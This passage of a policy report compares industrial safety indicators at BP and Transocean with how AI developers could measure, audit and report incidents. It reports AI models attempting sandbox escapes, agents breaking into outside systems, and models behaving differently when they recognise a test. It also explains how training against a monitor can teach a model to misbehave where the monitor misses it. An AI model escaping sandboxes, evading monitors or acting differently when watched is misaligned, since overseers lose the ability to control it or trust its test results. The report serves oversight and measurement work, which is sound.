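Someone with the whole industry's records could check for this, because fires that cost slightly less than $100,000 should be about as common as fires that cost slightly more. If the records had 30 fires between $90,000 and $100,000 but only 10 between $100,000 and $110,000, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about once in 900 times. API asks companies about the consequences of each event, so it could make this comparison.

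The tiers reduce the temptation to downgrade events, because a fire that drops out of Tier 1 still appears in Tier 2. A company that publishes both figures therefore gains much less from downgrading a fire than an AI developer would gain from downgrading an incident if it published only its most serious events.

### Transocean's safety bonuses for 2010

Under the bonus formula in Transocean's 2009 annual report, financial results determined 70 percent of an executive's bonus, safety 20 percent and new rigs 10 percent. The safety part had three measures:

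- the recordable injury rate
- the "total potential severity rate", for which the company scored each incident by the harm it could have done to people
- the number of dropped objects that could have caused a death or serious injury

For 2010, Transocean reported an injury rate of 0.74 and a potential severity rate of 35.4, which the bonus formula turned into a safety payout of 115 percent. The board's compensation committee then set the injury-rate part to zero because of the Gulf oil spill deaths, which lowered the payout to 67.4 percent. Safety made up a quarter of the executives' cash bonuses that year, according to Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011), so the committee's cut came to about 12 percent of a full bonus.

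Much of the result comes from averaging injuries across a large fleet, which made the worst offshore disaster in the company's records look like a small fluctuation. A death counts as one case, as it did in BP's rate, so the explosion added at most 28 cases. If the company's crews worked 40 million hours that year (an invented figure), a rate of 0.74 would mean 148 cases, and 28 fewer cases would give a rate of 0.60. On a single rig with 300,000 work hours, the same 28 cases would give a rate of 18.7.

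Transocean told shareholders that 2010 was "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". In correspondence that Transocean published, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, asked for a fuller basis for that claim. It wanted to know how the company calculated the two safety rates behind it, how they compared with those of earlier years, and how the Deepwater Horizon's severity rate compared with those of the roughly 130 other rigs. Transocean gave the SEC the rig comparison and several years of data, but the SEC pointed out that the disclosure to shareholders still lacked both.

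The committee also used its discretion inconsistently. Transocean had withheld all executive bonuses for 2009 after four deaths that year, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the National Wildlife Federation's *Gulf Spill Rig Owner*. Transocean's 2009 goal for potential severity was a rate below 30. If both documents use the same scale, the 2010 rate of 35.4 would have missed that goal, yet the committee left the resulting 67.4 percent in place. After widespread criticism, the executives donated their safety bonuses to the families of the 11 dead workers.

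None of this required anyone to falsify a figure. Dropped objects are among the ten leading causes of death and serious injury in the oil and gas industry, so paying people to prevent them was reasonable. But no part of the bonus depended on whether crews kept control of their wells.

### What nobody measured

BP had learned from Texas City that it needed leading indicators, and by 2009 its quarterly figures for the Gulf of Mexico had rows for the three that its board's safety committee had begun to monitor in 2006: overdue inspections, completed major accident risk assessments and closed actions from those assessments. Those rows contained no numbers, while the injury rows were complete and showed no days-away-from-work cases among BP's own staff. There was no row for kicks, which are unplanned flows of oil or gas into a well, although several rigs working for BP had experienced them.

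The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reviewed the performance contracts of BP employees connected to the Macondo well and found goals for injury rates but none for the condition of barriers. One former vice president for drilling described "incredible pressure" to reduce costs in 2008 and 2009, while his production targets rose. His successor's goals included reducing costs, and the unit cut its 2009 operating budget by about 10 percent. Because the contracts set targets for cost but not for well control, a manager could have neglected the wells without missing a target until a blowout occurred.

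Industry safety awards also relied on injury records. In 2010 the refiners' trade association gave its national safety award to Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, based on its record for the year before. A few weeks later, a heat exchanger there ruptured and killed seven workers. The association has since added API RP 754 data to its criteria. Insurance Journal (2012) reports that U.S. regulators and trade associations had also judged offshore safety largely by routine injuries, so BP and Transocean were following common practice.

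On-time safety fixes became rarer at Texas City after they stopped counting toward bonuses, while the pressure to save money continued. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Board, told reporters that BP's executives challenged their refineries in 2004 to cut their budgets by another 25 percent. These incentives could lead staff to neglect maintenance without being told to.

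A list of indicators can become a target that a company meets on paper. In January 2013, the CSB closed its recommendation that BP's executives use leading and lagging indicators at the refineries, because BP reported that it was tracking overdue inspections and other measures every quarter. The Board's summary lists the indicators without their values. The refineries may well have had good data, but the empty rows from the Gulf are a reason to ask for the values as well as the list.

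### How AI developers can get a better number

An AI developer can train a model to pass a test. The reward-hacking test described earlier has 25 scenarios. If they or close copies of them end up in the training data, the model can learn how to behave in those 25 without becoming more honest in any others. This can happen by accident because developers train on huge amounts of text from the internet, where people discuss published tests.

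A developer can also improve its score by testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best result. Suppose a model cheats in 4 percent of runs. In 125 runs, it has about a 4 percent chance of cheating at most once, for a measured rate of 0.8 percent or less. If the developer tests 20 slightly different versions, all equally likely to cheat, the chance that at least one scores that well is 54 percent. Reporting only that score would be misleading even though every test was fair. Publishing the number of versions tested and all of their scores would fix this.

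Models can behave differently when they detect a test. Refiners never had this problem, because a relief valve works the same way whether or not someone is inspecting it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that, by Anthropic's own account, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of test runs. How well that figure predicts behavior in real use depends on how often the model recognized the test. If it never tried to escape when it recognized the test, the rate in the other runs is 1.5 percent divided by the share of runs in which it did not recognize the test.

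| Share of test runs in which the model recognizes the test | Escape rate in the other runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 7.5% |

These shares are invented. A test can also overstate how badly a model behaves, since a model that thinks the test is a game may attempt things it would not do if it thought the stakes were real. In Anthropic's three breaches, the instructions described a live network as an offline simulation, so even a model that behaves well whenever it believes the stakes are real could have done harm.

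Training can make the problem worse. If a developer penalizes a model every time the monitor flags something, the number of flags will fall, either because the model has stopped misbehaving or because it has learned to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. Planted violations may not reveal which has happened, because the staff who write them imitate the old kind of misbehavior. A developer that wants to use its monitor as an indicator therefore has to keep it out of training or have a separate monitor that is never used in training.

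Finally, a developer can report fewer incidents by looking for them less. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts to get around safeguards, leave sandboxes and avoid monitoring. Four companies had disclosed only about 30 cases by October. Most of the incidents under investigation may be minor or blocked attempts, which belong in Tier 3, so the gap is not evidence of concealment. But a company that had never searched its records could truthfully report that it knew of no incidents.

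Transocean's president, Steven Newman, saw this problem seven months before the explosion. He complained in an email to colleagues that the company's leading indicators were "just different incident metrics" and suggested asking rig managers how many tasks had gone ahead without a safety discussion. He expected them all to answer zero, and he could then ask, "how do you KNOW that?" A manager would have to go out on deck and look to answer properly. A developer that reports zero events should have to answer the same question by giving its coverage and catch rate.

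### Defenses and what they cost

**Pairing opposing measures.** A monitor that flags every run will catch every violation, so the catch rate needs to be paired with the share of harmless runs the monitor flags by mistake. Staff can improve either figure by adjusting the monitor's sensitivity, but they can improve both only by building a better monitor. Reviewing the false alarms also takes time. If a developer has 2 million runs a quarter and the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent, reviewers have 20,000 false alarms to clear. At ten minutes each, that is about 3,300 hours, or more than six people working full time. Each pair also adds to the number of indicators, and speakers at the Board's 2012 hearing warned against having too many. Some companies reduce the number by combining several indicators into one, which makes a bad figure easier to miss.

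Keeping safety indicators out of pay removes the most direct reason to distort them. Mark Griffon, a member of the Board, told the hearing that its investigators still found companies linking bonuses to injury rates (CSB transcript). But Texas City's late fixes are evidence that people give a measure less attention once it stops affecting their income. Removing only the safety figures also gives the remaining measures more weight. If Transocean had deleted the safety part of its 2009 bonus formula and kept the rest, financial results would have made up 87.5 percent of the bonus instead of 70. A company that takes safety figures out of pay should therefore take out cost and speed too for the people who make safety decisions, which is a much larger concession. At an AI developer, whoever decides whether a model is ready would earn nothing extra for an on-time launch. Pay could still depend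 on specific repairs, such as closing a gap in a sandbox, if testers from another team confirm them.

Transocean's daily quota went wrong because it rewarded the number of cards. A company would do better to reward reports that lead to a repair and to track how long people wait for an answer. It also has to promise not to punish honest mistakes, which means giving up some of its power to discipline careless staff. If it fires an engineer for admitting that he connected a test network to the internet, the next engineer who makes a mistake will say nothing. The promise is hard to make credible. OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers for what Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* calls policy violations involving sensitive information. The dismissals may have been justified, but colleagues who cannot see the evidence may become more cautious about what they say.

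**Holding back some tests.** If an outside group keeps part of a test secret, a developer cannot train on that part. The group then compares scores on the published and secret parts. It needs about 770 independent runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of telling a 1 percent failure rate on the published part from 3 percent on the secret part. Secrecy also prevents other researchers from checking whether the hidden questions are sensible. Once a developer runs the test on its own computers, it has a copy of the questions, so the group must keep writing new ones.

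Replacing measures on a schedule, such as every year, gives staff less time to learn how to game each one. But every change interrupts the trend data, as API's new editions did. A company could also use a change to drop a goal it is about to miss, so it should announce the schedule in advance and preferably let someone else choose the replacements. Tests and planted violations are the best measures to rotate, because a model or its developers can learn them. It is worth counting unauthorized actions the same way for many years.

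Auditors can limit gaming by checking random samples of the raw records, but finding rare mistakes takes a large sample. By the rule of three, an auditor has to read about 60 records to have a 95 percent chance of finding a mistake if 5 percent are wrong, and about 3,000 if 1 in 1,000 is wrong. Reading 3,000 records at 20 minutes each would take 1,000 hours, and the records may contain customers' data and trade secrets. The auditor also has to judge the substance of the records. Transocean's last internal audit of the Deepwater Horizon covered the written plans that crews prepared before risky tasks, but its only comment on them was that they should mention the company's management system more. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that several of the plans were vague and left out the hazards of the particular well.

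A company has less reason to manipulate a leading measure if it reports the figure to a regulator instead of the public. API goes further and lets companies keep Tiers 3 and 4 to themselves. Griffon thought that public reporting had benefits and "possibly some drawbacks", depending on how much companies report and where. The Transocean correspondence shows a drawback of confidentiality, since the SEC had the comparison between rigs while shareholders had only the claim of a best year. Companies may also still manipulate confidential figures, because a regulator can impose penalties. A workable division would be for AI developers to give the regulator the detailed figures on gaps and waivers, and to publish the event counts, monitoring coverage and catch rate.

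If a developer could adopt only two of these methods, the best choices would be audits of raw records and pairs of measures. Audits can detect unreported and reclassified events if the sample includes records that the company has not marked as incidents. Pairs limit what a company gains from distorting a single figure. Neither method helps with a danger that nobody has thought to measure.

### Whether rules can work without a safety culture

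David Robinson helped write the kind of rules this report describes. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In 2026 he resigned and published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic. Business Today's *'Not nearly careful enough'* quotes him as writing that people concerned about AI should "look deeper than specific rules or new laws".

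Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, this means releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He argued that the approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that companies may soon be unable to recover from a failure and learn from it. He traced the approach to a culture of confidence and constant launches, in which people assume they can solve problems as they come up.

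He asked for two changes. The first was to hire people with safety experience from other fields. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues had ever worked on keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. The second was new science to ensure that more capable models "will make safe choices when we aren't looking". This request concerns models that can tell when they are being tested, a problem that a change in company culture would not solve alone.

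thezvi, who quotes the essay at length, makes a stronger claim than Robinson does: anyone determined to game a rule will find a way, so without a strong safety culture there is no hope. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI accepted Robinson's central criticism, that safety engineering from other industries has not taken root in AI. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, defended iterative deployment as a huge success, because if scaling further has become too dangerous, the company will have learned so by deploying. Miles Brundage replied that the term had given companies license to be sloppy, by releasing products with flaws that they already knew about. OpenAI's official answer was that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

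The history of BP is good evidence for Robinson's view. The Board concluded in 2007 that the company had a "broken safety culture", and many of the problems behind the explosion had already appeared in BP's own audits and reports (Dittrick, 2007, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*). As with its leak counts, BP had the information and did not act on it. Ian Whewell, a former head of offshore safety at the British regulator, told the 2012 hearing that an organization's culture helps determine whether the data its board receives are accurate or merely what the board would like to be true. If he is right, a poor culture makes the data that would reveal it less reliable.

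But some figures can expose a poor safety culture because the people responsible for that culture do not control them. The inspection company Lloyd's Register reviewed the safety culture of the Deepwater Horizon and presented its results on March 16, 2010, five weeks before the explosion. Workers told the reviewers about the fear of reprisals and the pointless cards, neither of which Transocean's count of cards could have revealed. Øyvind Lauridsen of Norway's petroleum safety regulator said at the hearing that an indicator is "an indicator of something, not the phenomena itself", so companies should check it against surveys, research and accident investigations.

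A developer could publish several measures of this kind. One is the share of events affecting outsiders that the developer found before the outsiders did. The Hugging Face case would have counted against OpenAI on this measure because the victim noticed first. Others are the time taken to notify the people affected and the share of staff who tell an independent surveyor that they could report a problem without harming their careers. A developer might still coach its employees before a survey, but it could not change logs held by an outside organization such as Hugging Face.

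Robinson's argument and the reply to it are largely compatible. Hiring from the nuclear and aviation industries, as he proposes, would bring in people who are used to working with indicators. A developer with a good culture still needs indicators, since confident and well-meaning people can overlook a danger as easily as careless ones. Culture matters most in how a company responds to an unwelcome result. Transocean had the review of its rig in March, and its president had expressed doubts about the indicators the previous September. Yet on the day of the explosion, visiting executives were aboard to help celebrate the rig's excellent injury rate.

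## Who collects, publishes and checks the numbers

When a refinery has a fire, the company that owns it uses API's definitions to decide which tier the fire belongs in, then reports it to API with the rest of the year's events. RP 754 does not require anyone outside the company to check the classification. API publishes combined totals for all the refineries that report, so a reader can follow the industry but can't look up one company. The figures for Tiers 3 and 4 stay at the plant.

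The standard binds only companies that agree to follow it, as the CSB noted in its 2012 assessment. Those companies must report Tiers 1 and 2 publicly, but the wording on reporting Tiers 3 and 4 is much looser. The Board considered the looser wording a fault because it can keep early warnings from the people an accident would hurt.

### How API's committee wrote the standard

After Texas City, the Board asked API and the United Steelworkers to jointly lead the drafting of a standard for process-safety indicators. It wanted government, environmental groups and scientists on the committee as well. The committee was to follow the rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits U.S. standards writers. The union joined the committee API formed, but withdrew in August 2009 in protest at the balance of votes between management and everyone else. API continued without it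 and published the standard, RP 754, in April 2010.

The Board's 2012 assessment listed nine shortcomings. Four concerned the numbers, including the rarity of Tier 1 and 2 events and the lack of common definitions for Tiers 3 and 4. Three concerned the committee, which had far too many industry members even before the union left, no experts in fields such as statistics, and hardly anyone from industries experienced with indicators, such as nuclear power. The two sets of faults may well be related. A statistician on the committee could have raised the problem of small numbers before publication, but the Board had to hire one afterward.

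One of the last two objections was that API had called the standard a "recommended practice", which left it unclear whether OSHA would treat it as accepted good engineering practice when enforcing its own process safety rules. The other was that the standard did too little to protect employees who report problems.

The Board kept its recommendation open in the hope of a better second edition, and closed it on October 25, 2022, after the third, as an "Acceptable Alternative Action". The committee still had no regulators, community leaders or environmental groups. The Board called this unfortunate but accepted it, because membership was voluntary, API had invited a broad range of people and ANSI had approved the result. The Board can only make recommendations, so it had little choice. According to its closing summary, the committee met ANSI's requirements, including the one for balance, so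 a committee can evidently meet them without any of the outsiders the Board had asked for.

### Outside checks on refineries and reactors

The Baker panel recommended that BP's board hire an independent monitor for at least five years to report to the board annually on how well the company was carrying out the panel's recommendations. It also recommended that the board report publicly on BP's progress. BP appointed Duane Wilson, a member of the panel, as the monitor.

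A monitor can visit plants and ask for records, unlike a trade association that adds up companies' submissions. But Wilson reported to the board of BP, the company he was monitoring, and his remit covered only its five U.S. refineries. The Macondo blowout happened during his term, in a part of BP outside that remit.

California goes further and requires refineries to report leading indicators to government. It rewrote its refinery safety rules after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, and since 2017 refineries have had to send local safety agencies a common set of figures each year. These include overdue inspections of pipes and vessels, overdue safety fixes, and temporary repairs still in place after their replacement date. API lets each company choose its own version of such measures and keep the results to itself.

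Common definitions make it possible to test whether these indicators predict accidents, but California alone has too few refineries for a quick answer. At the national rate, its dozen or so refineries would have about ten Tier 1 events a year in total. Even if the refineries with worse scores had twice as many events as the others, it would take about seven years to show this reliably.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses U.S. reactors, has a stronger system. Reactor operators submit the same indicators every quarter, such as unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. Inspectors check the data at the plant, and the commission publishes the results for each reactor by name. Commission official John Lubinski presented the system at the CSB hearing in 2012.

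After its 2012 review, the CSB concluded that regulators might also need a role in selecting and reporting process safety indicators. No agency has inspectors inside AI companies or can withhold a license from them, so governments have mostly relied on developers to report.

### What states and the EU require of AI developers

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.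 The state attorney general can sue to impose fines under the law, but the law does not require an outside auditor.

The 15 days run from discovery, so a developer that rarely searches its logs can take months to find an event and still report it on time. In the Medicare portal case in Australia, the agent got in during June, and OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a Guardian report. At least about half of the 84 days had passed before OpenAI knew, and a deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened only the remaining time.

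New York's RAISE Act applies from January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents to the state. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to handle the reports. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 follows the same general model and adds independent audits from 2028. The three states share the narrow definition that left out the Hugging Face breach, so New York's faster reporting would not have brought that breach to the state's attention.

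Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants the state to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach closely fits that description. But monitoring helps outsiders only if developers must also report what they find.

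The EU's code of practice sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. Developers that sign the code have two days to make an initial report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Reports go to the AI Office, and the European Commission can demand documents and fine developers. GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or routinely require developers to share the lessons with one another.

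Australia may soon introduce its own duties. Its government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the OpenAI incident, which commits it to consider mandatory incident reports and independent assessments of models. The prime minister has also promised a new AI safety regulator.

### The federal arrangements

Trump and six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company agrees to four layers of oversight:

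- technical controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from getting into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026, and they want the oversight committee to meet by January 31, 2027. The committee is also supposed to judge whether the company has kept to the accord.

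The accord's value as a check depends mostly on the auditors. It does not appoint a common auditor or specify a test method, and it leaves the companies to develop standards together. One company could ask its auditor to look at a single filter while another opened all its logs to its auditor, and both could say that an outsider had checked their controls. Board committees depend on the information they get, and BP left the rows for leading indicators in the Gulf of Mexico blank.

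The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that criticized Anthropic over the visa forms, has taken a firmer tone. In October it told AI companies that they must disclose incidents and repair the harm, and called this a national security obligation. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the statement did not specify penalties or means of enforcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the warning that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated".

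The legal position is less clear than the warning. A week after the statement, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, who heads the Force, said in a television interview that it was establishing how companies should report. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the Force was still considering mandatory reporting. The Force's recommendations are due in early February 2027. Hoefer reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, is in charge of designing the reporting process.

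The Force also plans to check what companies tell it. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said it would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports that the Force plans to audit how companies carry out the accord and work with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. The Force would have to rely on existing laws, and legal experts warn that product liability and anti-hacking laws were not written for AI models.

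The October practices from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are more detailed but voluntary. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask developers to share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and to tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate. The agencies also recommend outside auditors, and want companies to start or resume a training run only when senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. The most useful recommendation for anyone checking a figure later may be that developers preserve model weights and test environments as far as an investigation needs them.

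| Arrangement | What the developer does | When | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Reports critical safety incidents and summarizes its risk assessments | 15 days or 24 hours; summaries normally every three months | State officials, with no required audit |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Reports the same kinds of incident | 72 hours, from January 2027 | A new state office |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Undergoes independent audits | From 2028 | Independent auditors |
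| EU code of practice | Reports serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | The AI Office, with no required independent investigation |
| White House accord | Sets up an internal team, an auditor and a board committee | End of 2026; committee by January 31, 2027 | The company's auditor and its own board |
| Super Intelligence Force | Discloses incidents and repairs harm | Immediately | The Force, by means it has yet to settle |
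| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Shares incidents and near misses | As early as feasible for the public | Nobody |

Most reporting duties cover events that have already happened. None of the arrangements appears to require a developer to publish a rate, the number of runs it is based on or a measure of how well its safeguards work. A developer could meet every requirement in the table and still leave outsiders unable to tell whether it was getting safer.

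### Proposals for independent checks

GovAI wants mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It cites the Hugging Face breach, where voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. Texas City also supports this, since it took federal investigators to discover how often operators had previously overfilled the tower.

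Such an investigation depends on the records still existing, so GovAI also recommends that regulators specify which data developers must keep and require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent responsible. After the investigation, developers would have to submit plans to fix the failures, and regulators would follow up. BP's example shows why the follow-up matters, since the company agreed after Grangemouth that injury rates could mislead but kept relying on them.

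*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the general approach of SB 53. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence, which government bodies have a role in verifying. This evidence is meant to inform better rules later, since rules written too early could entrench the wrong methods. But the disclosure duties are already in force, while much of the capacity to verify is still missing. According to the report, California needs to strengthen its pool of evaluators and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

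The most detailed plan for verification comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define such an audit as rigorous checking by a third party, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and not just the product it sells. They propose four levels of assurance:

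- **Level 1** is the best that anyone does today. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe a particular system.
- **Level 2** involves more access, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at risk across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **Level 3** takes still less on trust.
- **Level 4** would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

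According to the paper, Levels 3 and 4 are not technically or organizationally feasible for now. Publishing the level next to the result would help with the accord's weakness, because readers could tell whether someone had checked one filter or examined the company.

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can pick a lenient one, so Brundage and colleagues call for standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and research into other ways to pay auditors. They also want a body to supervise auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed on U.S. stock exchanges. Some of the coauthors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and those organizations would gain from more demand for audits. That is a reason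 to look closely at who sets the requirements, although it does not make the argument wrong.

Strict waiting periods would leave governments and auditors with fewer people to hire from an already small field, but weak rules would let people check a developer they hope to work for. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since moved to the California office that receives incident reports, one to Anthropic and one, an adviser, to OpenAI.

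### Protecting staff who report

An auditor sees a company for a few weeks, while its staff are there all year, so staff need to be able to report problems without reprisals. The CSB wanted RP 754 to include a firm ban on reprisals, which an American standard for occupational health and safety already had. This protection matters even more at an AI developer, because people outside the company can see a fire at a plant but not an AI agent leaving its sandbox.

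SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who disclose information about catastrophic danger or violations of the act, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Those employees can sue over retaliation. For other violations, only the state can go to court. Developers must also set up an internal channel for reports.

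Suppose an engineer who builds test environments finds that her team left three sandbox escapes out of the quarterly count. Assessing risk is not her job, and three small escapes may not amount to a catastrophic danger, so she might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report illegal conduct, and leaving events out of a voluntary count may not be illegal. A state that wants accurate indicators would have to protect anyone, including contractors, who reports a false or missing figure.

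Companies also want legal protection when they report incidents. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report describes what failed and what engineers knew, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to establish. GovAI suggests testing a safe harbor, meaning some relief from penalties in return for early and candid reports. The Force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's website.

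A safe harbor should cover only events that the company reports first. If a company could claim relief after an employee or a victim had exposed the event, it would have no reason to report early. The safe harbor should also not reduce what the company owes the people it harmed.

Another option is to send reports to an organization that has no power to punish. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares nine safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulatory and a non-regulatory agency as an important part of the design. The law could require AI developers to report the most serious events to a regulator, and they could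 report near misses to an agency such as NIST.

### Who should write a common standard

Several groups could already write a standard. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. Developers also have a private agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats such as unauthorized access to models, and worrying capabilities, but it is unclear how the companies use it. Either group could probably agree on definitions quickly, because its members know the technology and have similar interests. But a standard from either would have the same fault that led the steelworkers to leave API's committee, and no union would be there to object.

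NIST is a better choice. It is not a regulator, so developers have less reason to be guarded with it, and it already involves some outsiders. MeriTalk reports that more than 400 people from government, industry, academia, standards organizations and civil society took part in NIST's workshop on AI incidents, and that NIST plans a standing community to continue the work. The task group on agents is narrower, since NIST intends it for organizations that develop and evaluate agents.

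Experience with RP 754 suggests that developers should hold no more than a third of the committee's votes. Other seats should go to a statistician, people with experience of indicators in nuclear power or aviation, the state offices that receive reports, and organizations that agents have broken into, such as Hugging Face. Most employees of AI developers have no union, so they might have to elect a representative. This committee would argue more and work more slowly than one that developers controlled, but it could save time by starting with only the definitions of an AI safety event and a tool-using run, and leaving severity points and thresholds for later editions.

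NIST cannot make anyone use the result, but states could, by writing the definitions into their reporting rules. That would also avoid the CSB's doubt about the legal standing of a recommended practice. Even Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concludes that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. In the meantime, it suggests that standards organizations and auditors could do this on a voluntary basis.

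### How an auditor could confirm one figure

Under the illustrative monitoring pledge described earlier, a run counts as checked only if a monitor reviews its full record. Suppose the developer reports that 1,970,000 of its 2 million tool-using runs from January to March 2027 were checked, or 98.5 percent, narrowly missing its target of 99 percent. The procedure and figures below are this report's own illustration of how an auditor could confirm that percentage.

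1. **Ask for the definitions in force on January 1, and every change since.** If the developer stopped counting a type of run in February, the auditor recalculates the quarter under the original definition.

2. **Count the runs from a record that the monitoring team does not keep.** The software that assigns jobs to computers has its own log. Suppose it lists 2,050,000 tool-using runs, and the developer can show that 30,000 of them were restarts of the same job. The published total then left out 20,000 runs. The correct total is 2,020,000, and the coverage falls to 97.5 percent.

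3. **Read a random sample of the runs that the developer says it checked.** The auditor picks 300 from the 1,970,000 and asks for the full record and the monitor's time-stamped result for each. Suppose the monitor had read only the first part of six of them. If 2 percent of all the checked runs have the same fault, about 39,000 of them should not count, and the coverage is 95.6 percent. At 20 minutes a record, this step takes 100 hours.

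4. **List the runs that nobody checked, by team and by model.** There are 50,000 of these. If they are spread evenly across the company, the cause may be a minor technical fault. If they all came from training the newest model, the average hides the most important gap.

5. **Start some runs without warning.** The auditor launches 60 harmless runs from ordinary staff accounts and looks for them in both logs. This can reveal whether staff can run a model without leaving a trace in either log, which step 2 can't. If all 60 appear, the rule of three says that up to 5 percent of runs could still be missing.

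6. **Interview engineers without their managers.** The auditor asks whether they know of any way to use a model outside the normal system, and whether anyone has needed to. The answers may explain what the logs show, or point to computers that the auditor did not know about.

The sample of 300 is small, so the auditor should give a range. With six faults, the coverage could plausibly be from 93 to 97 percent. The developer would have missed its target by more than it said. The public statement could explain this in two sentences without revealing anything about how the monitors work.

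Brundage and colleagues recommend letting the audited company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Here, the developer might show that two of the six records were complete, and the auditor would recalculate. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that findings lapse when the facts behind them change. If the developer adopted a new monitoring system in April, the result would still hold for the first quarter but not for later ones.

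These steps would probably fit Level 2. They would catch careless counting and most attempts to make the figure look better, but a developer determined to deceive could alter both logs and coach its engineers. If the developer rents its computers from a cloud company, the auditor can also check that company's bills, which show how much computing time the developer paid for.
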